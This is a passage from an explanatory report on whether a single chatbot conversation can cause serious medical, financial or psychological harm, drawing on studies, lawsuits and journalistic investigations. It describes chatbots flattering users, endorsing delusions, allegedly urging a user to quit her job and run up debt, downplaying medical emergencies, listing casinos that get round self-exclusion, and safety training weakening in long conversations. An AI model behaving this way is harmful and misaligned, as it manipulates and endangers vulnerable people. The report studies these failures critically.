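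A single answer could have started this, but the poisoning took about three months of meals. Any relative, pharmacist or family doctor who heard about the new salt could have stopped it by asking what was in it. The case fails the second and third tests because the poisoning was slow and the man recovered. It is useful here mainly because many people cite it as an example of a single chatbot answer injuring someone.

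### How often is the advice unsafe?

Three cases cannot show whether dangerous answers are rare. Researchers usually test this by inventing patients and grading what a chatbot tells them, but that doesn't show how it responds to real people who ask vague questions and leave things out. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used real conversations in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a crowdworking site, to donate their complete chat histories, with names and similar details removed. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555, from 754 users, were about health.

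A team of doctors could not easily grade that many, so the researchers used a language model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It rated each reply on the likelihood and severity of harm and the quality of the warnings, then gave it an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk.

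| Country | Health conversations | Rated high-risk | Users with at least one high-risk conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 51.6% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 61.7% |

Most of the conversations looked fine. The median score was 6 and the most common score was 7. The risk was concentrated in conversations where people asked about their own symptoms, conditions and medicines. Between a third and a half of those were high-risk, compared with roughly a tenth of conversations where people wanted general health information.

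The researchers drew 100 health conversations from each country to see what was going wrong. Of these 400 conversations, 128 had high-risk scores, and one of the two authors read and labelled them all. In 61 of them ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. Some conversations fell into both groups. In one case ChatGPT gave drug doses to a pregnant user without telling her to consult anyone, and in another it advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

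The 61 are a share of the conversations that the judge had already flagged, so these figures don't mean that 48% of ChatGPT's health advice is wrong. The 400 also contained a higher proportion of high-risk conversations (32%) than the full collection did, so the shares can't be applied directly to the full collection.

The larger weakness is the grading. The author who checked the 128 flagged cases found a concrete fault in every one, which is reassuring, but this author knew the judge had flagged them and was looking for faults. The paper reports no check by clinicians. Because each conversation is scored by its worst reply, long conversations also have more chances to fail than short ones. The users were paid volunteers and, in India and Pakistan, mostly young men, so the rates describe them better than they describe whole countries.

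For 5,657 conversations, the researchers could also build a profile of the user from what that person had told ChatGPT earlier. When the judge saw the profile, the high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, and about a quarter of the conversations it had rated acceptable turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. For example, ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises that would be harmless for most people to a user whose history of bowel surgery made them dangerous. The judge's instructions changed slightly between the two passes, allowing it to mark down replies to very vulnerable people. Even so, its separate ratings of likelihood, severity and warnings, which used the same scales both times, all moved in the same direction.

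Smaller studies suggest the same problem but don't establish how often it occurs. In a study by Si and colleagues (2024), summarised by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, researchers posed as patients with diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which it got the diagnosis right. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) describes a study in which several chatbots answered just over half of health questions correctly. For *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, Fowler picked a dozen real ChatGPT conversations and asked a doctor to score them. The title gives the range of the verdicts, and twelve hand-picked conversations can show little more than that.

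### Have newer models improved the advice?

OpenAI's defence in the Wan case, that newer models do better, is plausible. SFGATE reports that the version Nelson used scored 32% on the "realistic" health conversations in OpenAI's own tests and 0% on the "hard" ones. It also reports that a more advanced model released by August 2025 still scored below 70% on the realistic set.

The donated conversations show no such progress, at least until late 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped health conversations by the model that answered them. The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, including from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 4.6% to 30.4% in Nigeria. With GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, it fell to 13.8% in India and 10.0% in Nigeria, while the results in Brazil and Pakistan were less clear. The GPT-5.2 figures come from 30 to 282 conversations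 per country.

Worse medical knowledge seems very unlikely to explain the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The researchers suggest that newer models refuse less and keep people talking longer. Longer conversations would raise the high-risk share under this scoring even if each reply were equally safe. People may also have asked harder questions as they came to trust the product, though the rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of question. Among 240 users who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the high-risk share rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. The researchers claim only that the risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. Their data end in February 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

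### When the wrong answer is "you can wait"

The drug cases involved people doing something dangerous, but a chatbot can also do harm by persuading someone not to seek care. Treatment for a stroke, a heart attack or a severe infection works much better in the first hours, and a person who goes to bed because a chatbot reassured them may lose most of that time by morning. The mistake is also hard for anyone else to notice, because a relative who would object to a strange new pill has no reason to object to someone resting.

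In a 2026 study in Nature Medicine, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January to answer medical questions. They collected 960 answers to 60 cases written by clinicians, varying details such as the patient's background and whether friends made light of the symptoms. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but worse on cases such as a dangerous complication of diabetes, where it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed a hospital at once. The patients were invented and the variations deliberately difficult, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often it fails in real emergencies.

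Real users get similar answers, though. In eight of the 128 high-risk conversations, the chatbot played down how severe or urgent a problem was. In one, the user had chest pain brought on by exertion, a classic warning sign of heart disease, and ChatGPT listed only harmless causes.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, says this kind of reassurance nearly killed him. He sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, usually caused by a blood clot. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* also reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. The suit says the advice was often mixed with spiritual guidance and led him to delay care until the embolism, according to Law360's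 *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. These are so far only allegations. The case would count as a single-conversation harm only if the decisive reassurance came in the last session before the embolism. If the delay built up over weeks of chats, it would belong with Wan's case.

Quick advice from a chatbot can also save people. In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, recounts waking from a nap with red spots all over her legs and describing them to ChatGPT. It told her that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Without the chatbot, she might have waited to see whether the spots faded. Any estimate of the harm from bad reassurance has to be weighed against cases like hers, which are no easier to count than the deaths of people who waited.

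### Why an unsafe answer is not yet an injury

A high-risk reply hurts someone only if they believe it and act on it, nobody else catches the error in time, and the danger is real in their case. Most chest pain, for example, does not turn out to be a heart attack. Nelson went through most of this sequence on 17 May, when ChatGPT reassured him about a symptom that might have been the start of a fatal overdose, and he lived. A grader would have rightly marked that reply as dangerous, but it would not appear in any count of injuries.

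The one-in-five figure can't be converted into a number of people harmed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they measured risk and did not track users' health, and they don't know how many users did what ChatGPT suggested. Some people evidently do act on such advice. According to a West Health-Gallup survey cited by George Washington University, about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a health professional because of a chatbot, though many of them presumably didn't need one.

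A good answer from a model also doesn't guarantee a good decision by the person using it. In a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford and published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using those models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and they chose the right level of care no more often than the control group.

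The trouble arose partly because participants left out important details and partly because they did not pick the right suggestion from the several the model offered. All three models are now old, and OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but only a new trial with human participants could show that, because the old models already did well when the researchers tested them alone. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario at leisure. Someone who is frightened, intoxicated or short of sleep would probably leave out more.

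## Has a single conversation led to financial ruin?

There is little evidence that a single conversation has ruined anyone financially. A wrong answer about a drug can kill someone the same night, but losing a job, a home and a good credit record usually takes longer. The people who have sued OpenAI over lost jobs and debts describe declines that took weeks or months, and their lawyers' public summaries don't say how much money they lost.

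### Hannah Madden's resignation and debts

Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old from North Carolina, has the strongest claim of this kind. Her suit is one of seven against OpenAI that the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) and the Tech Justice Law Project announced on 6 November 2025. Four of the suits concern people who died, including Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking. The other three concern Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who survived.

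Madden, an account manager at a technology company, started using ChatGPT for work in 2024. By June 2025 she was also asking it about spirituality, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025). Her lawyers allege that ChatGPT began to write as if it were a divine being, encouraged her to quit her job, praised her resignation and advised her to overdraw her bank account. When she worried about her debt, it allegedly replied, "You're not building debt. You're building alignment." Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* adds that ChatGPT encouraged her to max out her credit cards and told her that divine forces would wipe out the debt. She was placed in psychiatric care against her will and later faced bankruptcy and eviction.

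If the spiritual conversations began in June, these events took at most about five months. Tech Justice Law says the manipulation went on throughout 2025. On either timeline, the case fails the first test, because the resignation and the borrowing were separate decisions and the alleged encouragement continued through both.

One exchange may still have mattered more than the rest. According to the lawyers, Madden told ChatGPT that she regretted resigning, and it replied that staying would have dimmed her light. Employers sometimes take back someone who changes their mind within a few days, so a reply urging her to ring her manager might have saved her job. But the lawyers' summaries don't include the date of this exchange, and it may already have been too late to ask.

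Nobody seems to have read her chats at the time, though there was plenty of time to do so. Her family and friends were worried and asked the police to check on her, and ChatGPT allegedly told her that she didn't have to let them in. It is harder to say whether she would have lost the money anyway. Severe mental illness, particularly mania, can lead people to spend recklessly without a chatbot. But her lawyers describe her as self-sufficient before 2025, and her regret and worry about debt suggest that she was still open to persuasion.

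### The other survivors

Brooks's decline was the fastest of the three. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes him as a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario who had used ChatGPT for emails and other work for nearly two years. In May 2025 he began to discuss mathematics with it. It allegedly told him he had discovered a new layer of mathematics that could break the most advanced security systems, and urged him to patent the discovery. His lawyers say ChatGPT became the centre of his world in less than a month. By the time he stopped believing it, he had suffered economic loss and damage to his reputation.

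Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling him the truth, and each time it allegedly reassured him. None of those reassurances stands out as decisive, so his case fails the first test too. Asking so often also suggests that he was looking for a reason to stop, so an honest answer might well have limited his losses.

Irwin, who is 30 and from Wisconsin, came to believe he had found a way to travel faster than light. He lost his job and by May 2025 needed inpatient psychiatric care. The Social Media Victims Law Center alleges that ChatGPT praised his theories, but nothing in its summary suggests that ChatGPT advised him to leave work. He more likely lost the job because he was ill. Losing a job is a serious financial harm, but this isn't a case of someone following bad financial advice.

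OpenAI called the seven cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. The Superior Court of California has grouped Madden's and Brooks's suits with Stephanie Gray's and the other ChatGPT cases.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced two newer lawsuits, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. The announcement describes psychological injuries that may never heal but mentions no lost savings or debts, so neither case can yet be counted as an example of financial harm.

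### Slow beliefs and quick payments

The belief that makes a person want to send money may take weeks to form, even though sending it takes seconds. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no history of mental illness who used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks. He came to believe he had developed a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. According to the paper, ChatGPT consistently reinforced this belief. He contacted several politicians about his method and later entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

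Østergaard mentions no trading losses in the summary. If the man had put his savings into the method one evening, the trade would have looked like harm from a single session, but most of the influence would have come from the eight weeks before it. Shamblin's last night presents the same problem, because a short final session followed months of influence.

People who are thinking clearly can also suffer financial harm. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports on a Californian who allegedly relied on ChatGPT for confidentiality agreements that turned out to be defective. A chatbot can draft a bad contract in one session, but a confidentiality agreement usually costs its owner nothing until somebody breaks it, and a lawyer can correct it before then. The suit also alleges other inaccurate guidance, so the loss may not have come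 from a single answer.

### Which losses are final?

Whether someone can recover their money depends mostly on how they paid and who received it. A card issuer can reverse a payment if the goods never arrived or if somebody else used the card, but it usually won't if the customer just regrets the purchase.

Cooling-off periods let people reverse some decisions they regret. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people who buy most kinds of goods online can cancel for any reason within 14 days of delivery. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases. Borrowers in the EU and the UK can also usually withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, but they must repay what they borrowed, so this doesn't help someone who has already spent the money.

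Cryptocurrency transfers are much harder to reverse, because no bank can recall one after the network has confirmed it, and the sender normally depends on the recipient to send it back. Someone who has only bought cryptocurrency or shares can still sell them, perhaps at a loss. A gambler has nothing to sell once a bet is settled, and the European cooling-off rules exclude gambling.

Delusion may also give a person grounds to undo a purchase. English courts can set aside a contract if one side was too ill to understand it, but generally only if the other side knew or should have known. An online shop that receives an ordinary order at one in the morning has no reason to suspect that the buyer is ill.

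An invented example shows how much the method of payment matters. Two people in France each spend their entire €10,000 savings in one night on a business idea that a chatbot has called brilliant. The first sends the money in cryptocurrency to a stranger who promised to invest it, and the second orders a laser cutter from an online shop. The next morning, each tells a sister, who talks them out of the idea. The first person has still lost €10,000, while the second cancels the order and loses nothing, or perhaps €150 if the machine has already shipped and has to be returned.

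If the sisters hear nothing for six weeks, the second person can no longer cancel, but might sell the machine for €6,000, losing €4,000. The first person's loss has not changed since the first morning. Both followed equally bad advice equally fast, but only the first suffered irreversible harm before anyone else could help.

Resigning from a job can cost as much, even for someone with no savings. Someone who takes home €2,500 a month and needs four months to find another job also loses €10,000, and in many countries people who resign have to wait for unemployment benefit or don't receive it at all. A resignation email takes a minute to write, and an employer may agree to ignore it the next morning but usually doesn't have to. Quitting a job is therefore one of the likelier ways for a single session to do lasting financial damage, even though the money runs out gradually afterwards.

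Probably only some of Madden's losses were reversible. Bankruptcy can cancel many card debts and overdrafts, but it stays on a person's credit record for years, and it cannot restore Madden's job or home.

### What chatbots tell people who want to gamble

Online gambling is probably the easiest way to lose everything in one session, because a person can get the name of a casino from a chatbot, then immediately open an account and bet their savings. None of the cases above happened this way, but journalists have tested whether chatbots will name a casino.

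*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes how reporters spent two weeks questioning seven chatbots in ten European countries, using the national languages. The seven were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat and Meta AI. Some prompts asked for the casinos with the biggest bonuses, and others for sites that don't ask new customers to prove their age. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no European licence. In Greece, ChatGPT recommended ten casinos, and the reporters found all of them on the Greek regulator's blacklist.

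The replies about self-exclusion are more troubling. Gamstop in the United Kingdom and Oasis in Germany let people block their own access to every legal online gambling site in their country. When the reporters asked for casinos outside Gamstop, all seven chatbots named sites that could let a person get round the block. People who have never signed up to Gamstop have little reason to want such a list, so asking for one is a fairly good sign of a gambling problem. People sign up to protect themselves when the urge to gamble is stronger, and one reply from a chatbot can undo that protection.

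Some replies included warnings. ChatGPT told players to make their own safety checks, and in France Copilot listed ten casinos without identity checks while saying it did not encourage their use. As with the sedative advice to Sam Nelson, a warning probably does little when the same reply contains what the person wanted. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos.

OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and gave factual information and lawful alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with a list of casinos outside Gamstop, unless OpenAI counts the list as factual information. Google said that Gemini is designed to be helpful while pointing out risks where appropriate, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*.

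The investigation shows that these sites were easy to get from chatbots in early 2026, but it can't show how much money anyone lost as a result. Peigné and Portocarrero don't say how many replies the "three quarters" refers to, and many of the prompts asked directly for risky sites. A determined gambler could probably have found some of the same casinos with a search engine. The prompts they describe also come from people looking for somewhere to bet. A user who says they have lost the rent and want to win it back might get a very different answer, and that case is more important to test.

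*AI Gambling Bot Study Shows Risks Of LLMs* reports on a South Korean study from September 2025 in which language models placed bets themselves and tended to chase their losses and bet until they were broke. The result doesn't show what the models would advise a person to do.

Comparable tests with users in heavy debt are hard to find. A useful test would need more than one question, because Madden's lawyers allege that ChatGPT pushed her to quit her job before it encouraged her to overdraw her account. A model that gives sensible advice about overdrafts when first asked might still approve of one after repeatedly praising the user's plans.

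## How can one conversation lead a person to act?

Several things usually have to go wrong in sequence for a chatbot's reply to lead to harm. A vulnerable person asks for something, and the chatbot misreads the situation or agrees too readily. Its reply removes a doubt or a practical obstacle, and the person acts without consulting anyone else. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, largely with healthy volunteers or invented questions, because no ethical experiment could take a person in danger through all of them.

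The trouble often starts when people leave important details out of their question, as even the healthy volunteers in the Oxford medical trial did. The model then has to ask for those details or guess.

### Why models agree too readily

Developers rely partly on human ratings to finish training a chatbot. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers as those people would. Developers then adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree.

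Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of training, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes like this:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly the developer optimizes for high scores. Sycophancy grows when the exponential term gives a larger average boost to answers that endorse a user's false belief than to answers that correct it. When $\beta$ is small, this depends only on which kind of answer scores higher on average.

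Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, agreeing answers always score one point more than correcting ones, and $\beta$ is 1. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 73%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to just under 3%. Training therefore increases agreement most where the model had no firm answer before. Models usually have firm answers about capital cities, but their initial rate of agreement is probably much closer to 50% on a question like whether to quit a job.

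Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting more strongly for high scores increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so human feedback evidently doesn't favour agreement everywhere. The prompts were mostly quiz questions, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would agree with someone in despair.

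Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed to that April's GPT-4o update flattering users and "urging impulsive actions". Users also tend to rate a reply before they experience its consequences, so their ratings can't reflect what the advice led to.

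### How a reply removes a doubt or an obstacle

It is fairly easy to detect when a model agrees with a wrong fact, but harder to check whether it approves of what a user has done. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

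The study also tested models on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including self-harm. When models took an explicit side, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. But a typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the statements, so it endorsed a much smaller share of the full set.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how a model's approval affects people by asking 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with a model set up either to endorse their actions or not to. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also trusted the model more and thought its answers were better. The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to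 people unusually easy to influence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), the version published in *Science* under the same title, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that a single interaction was enough to produce these effects.

This is the best experimental evidence that one conversation can remove a doubt. But the researchers deliberately chose fairly mild conflicts, and they measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The live chats changed intentions less than convictions, and the effect on behaviour may well be smaller still. The participants also had no particular need for the model's approval. According to Hannah Madden's lawyers, she had already resigned with ChatGPT's encouragement when she told it she regretted resigning, and it reassured her.

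Removing a practical obstacle works differently, because the person may already want to act and lack only a name, a plan or the right words. A chatbot might list casinos outside Gamstop for a gambler who has blocked their own access, or write a good resignation letter for someone who is angry with their manager at midnight. Small obstacles can protect people by slowing them down. Suicidal crises are often short, so a delay can save a life. The evidence that removing obstacles leads people to act comes mainly from individual cases, since researchers can't ethically give dangerous help to people at risk to see who uses it.

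### Why a dangerous request can look harmless

Someone might tell a chatbot that they have gambled away the rent and can't stop. Forty messages later, after some talk about football, they ask how quickly a payday loan arrives. On its own, this is an ordinary factual question, and most people who ask it are in no special danger. The earlier message is the only sign that a quick, helpful answer could cost this person another month's rent.

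The model may fail to make that connection. If both messages are in the same conversation, the model usually has the earlier one but may give it too little weight compared with the plain wording of the latest request. If they are in separate conversations, it may not have the warning at all. OpenAI acknowledged both problems in May 2026. After it trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs, its own tests on suicide, self-harm and violence showed large improvements, which implies that earlier versions often missed such signs. The work did not cover gambling or debt.

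Developers can't prevent these harms by making a chatbot treat every request as a warning sign. A chatbot that answered every question about loans with concern about gambling would annoy nearly everyone who asked, and people would probably learn to reveal less. OpenAI therefore has to identify rare dangerous conversations among hundreds of millions of safe ones, often from a single remark made many messages earlier.

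ChatGPT has a second layer of protection, a classifier (an automatic filter) meant to block replies that break its safety rules. In its statement of 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that some of these replies had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

### Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

In the same statement, OpenAI admitted that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations, but it gave no figures and did not explain why.

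Part of the explanation is probably how these models produce text. A model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole thread, including its own earlier replies. At the start, its training largely determines how it responds. After several hundred messages, the thread also contains many examples of how the chatbot talks to this user, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. If those examples are affectionate and approving, a sudden firm refusal fits the pattern badly. Developers may also train and test models more on short exchanges than on very long ones, which would leave the model with less training in refusing late in a conversation.

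Zane Shamblin's last night doesn't quite fit this pattern, because ChatGPT gave him a hotline number only near the end. But he had been talking with it for months, so its safeguards might already have been weak when that session began.

### What the chat logs of 19 people contain

The most detailed public evidence on how such conversations develop is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, released in March 2026. Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

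A team that included a psychiatrist read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot endorses a delusion". They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the results, people coded 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. The model's answers matched those of the human majority 78% of the time, although agreement was much worse for some codes.

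On average, chatbots endorsed a delusion in about 29% of their messages, and users did so in 15.5% of theirs. The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The category is very broad and includes ordinary encouragement and summaries of what the user has said, both of which are common in harmless conversations.

Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, and two of the researchers confirmed every one by hand. They did not confirm the codes for the chatbot's responses this way, so the table also shows how each of those codes performed in the smaller check.

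| What the chatbot did after a suicidal message | Share of cases | Messages with this code that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% | 5 of 10 |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help | 56.4% | 7 of 10 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 3 of 10 |

The figure in the last row has drawn the most attention, but it is the least reliable. If only about three in ten of those codes are right, the true share could be nearer 3% than 10%, though a check of ten messages is too small to be sure. The figure in the middle row is probably too high as well, so the chatbots probably discouraged self-harm or offered help in fewer than half of the cases. Only three of the 19 people sent five or more suicidal messages, so these percentages largely describe a few individuals.

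One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. This person already believed that the AI was sentient and had told it they loved it, so the last session, like Shamblin's, built on what had come before.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. It was more than 50% longer after a chatbot message that claimed or implied sentience. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and turn romantic. The researchers did not find the same pattern for bad replies about self-harm, so these results can't confirm that chatbots handle suicidal messages worse as a conversation grows.

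The choice of sample limits what all of these figures can show. The participants, many of whom came through a support group, volunteered because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from GPT-4o. As with the suicide cases, there is no comparison group, so we can't tell whether chatbots flattered these users more than they flatter contented ones.

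### How a bad reply leads to another

A second study of the same 19 people supports the idea that a chatbot's own replies help keep it producing delusional messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that gradually fades. They estimated separately how much the user influenced the chatbot, how much the chatbot influenced the user, and how much each influenced their own later messages.

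The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest on average, roughly tripling the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, it raised those odds more than sevenfold. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker, raising the odds of a delusional message by about half on average. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one. Their data concern delusions, but a chatbot that has agreed for two hours that someone's life is hopeless may well have the same difficulty recovering.

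### Do people do what a chatbot advises?

People often act on a chatbot's personal advice after one conversation, at least when the advice is sensible. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. The trial recruited 2,302 adults to represent the British population. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

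People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. The researchers used language models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of people followed even the high-stakes advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This increase is small, but ChatGPT may have far more information about a regular user than this chatbot had about a participant. Sycophancy as a whole made no clear difference, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery to a higher rate of following advice.

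The advice did little to improve people's well-being. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups did not differ.

These results show that an ordinary chatbot can influence what ordinary people do, but they don't transfer easily to someone in crisis. The participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice when they hadn't, because that seemed like the right answer. The researchers had also told them to treat the advice with caution. An automatic filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial never tested whether people would follow dangerous advice. The participants also had weeks to think and talk to others before acting, whereas the most worrying cases in this report took only hours.

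A crisis could raise or lower the figure. Someone who has not slept may be worse at spotting bad advice, but may also lack the energy to follow good advice. In the trial, people with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, though 62% of them still did. The kind of advice matters too. Alice Carrier immediately rejected ChatGPT's suggestion of a crisis line, and the trial provides no evidence that people will follow a protective suggestion as readily as one they were hoping to hear.

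*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. This is only partly reassuring, because language models are very good at writing plausible justifications, even for bad advice.

### Why nobody else hears about it

A friend or relative who knew about the process could interrupt it at any point, but this is less likely at night. In the hours before they died, Adam Raine, Sam Nelson and Shamblin were all writing to ChatGPT between midnight and dawn, when most people who might have intervened were asleep.

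The replies can also draw attention away from other people. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it. Moore and colleagues found that 17 of their 19 participants received at least five messages in which the chatbot claimed to understand or support them in a way that others did not. Sixteen of the 19 told the chatbot at least five times that they felt alone or cut off. Lonely people already have fewer people to consult, so the logs can't show how much of the isolation the chatbots caused.

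### Had the person already decided?

Alternatively, people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger, and it may only repeat what they already intend. According to City AM's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledges that people who use its chatbot may already be struggling, and it avoids claims about cause. Earlier technologies offer some support for this view, since radio and television shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them, as Mehta and colleagues point out.

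Their study is the most direct test so far. They compared their full model with a version in which the chatbot echoes the user but doesn't influence them, and the full model fitted the logs much better. The chatbot's messages helped predict whether the user's next message would be delusional, even after they accounted for the user's own earlier messages. This makes pure echoing less plausible, but it doesn't prove influence. A week without sleep, for example, could make someone write things that draw stranger replies, and could also make their next message stranger, whatever the chatbot wrote. The study also measured what people typed, which is only a rough guide to what they believed.

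The chatbot influenced the user for longer than the user influenced the chatbot, but the effect of any one reply still fell by half in less than one of the user's turns. The effect built up only when delusional replies kept coming. A delusional belief therefore probably takes a long run of bad replies to form, which a session of several hours can easily contain. With practical advice, a single wrong answer about a medicine can be enough to cause harm.

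Proof of an earlier plan can't settle the question either, because a person who has a plan may still be undecided about it, as Shamblin seems to have been. Researchers could get better evidence by checking existing logs to see whether the plan, the timing and the reasons appear first in the user's messages or in the chatbot's. If the chatbot only reflects what users say, new elements should almost always come from the user.

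Companies could test whether a chatbot's reply affects what a person does, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Two people in nearly the same state who write nearly the same message can get different replies by chance, and with enough such pairs a company could compare what happened next. If a person's intention alone determines what they do, the outcomes should be about the same whichever reply they got. But the outcomes are hard to learn, because a company can see that someone has stopped writing but not why. It would need users' consent to link their chats to medical records.

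An ethical trial could compare two replies that clinicians consider safe. One group of users in distress might get a crisis number, and another might get the same number and a question about who could come over that night. If more people in the second group reached another person, the wording of the reply would have changed what they did.

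## How common are such harms?

Nobody knows how often a single conversation with a chatbot leads to serious harm, and no public source appears to count such cases. The published figures count conversations with people who seem to be at risk, bad replies, or deaths that followed a conversation but were not necessarily caused by it.

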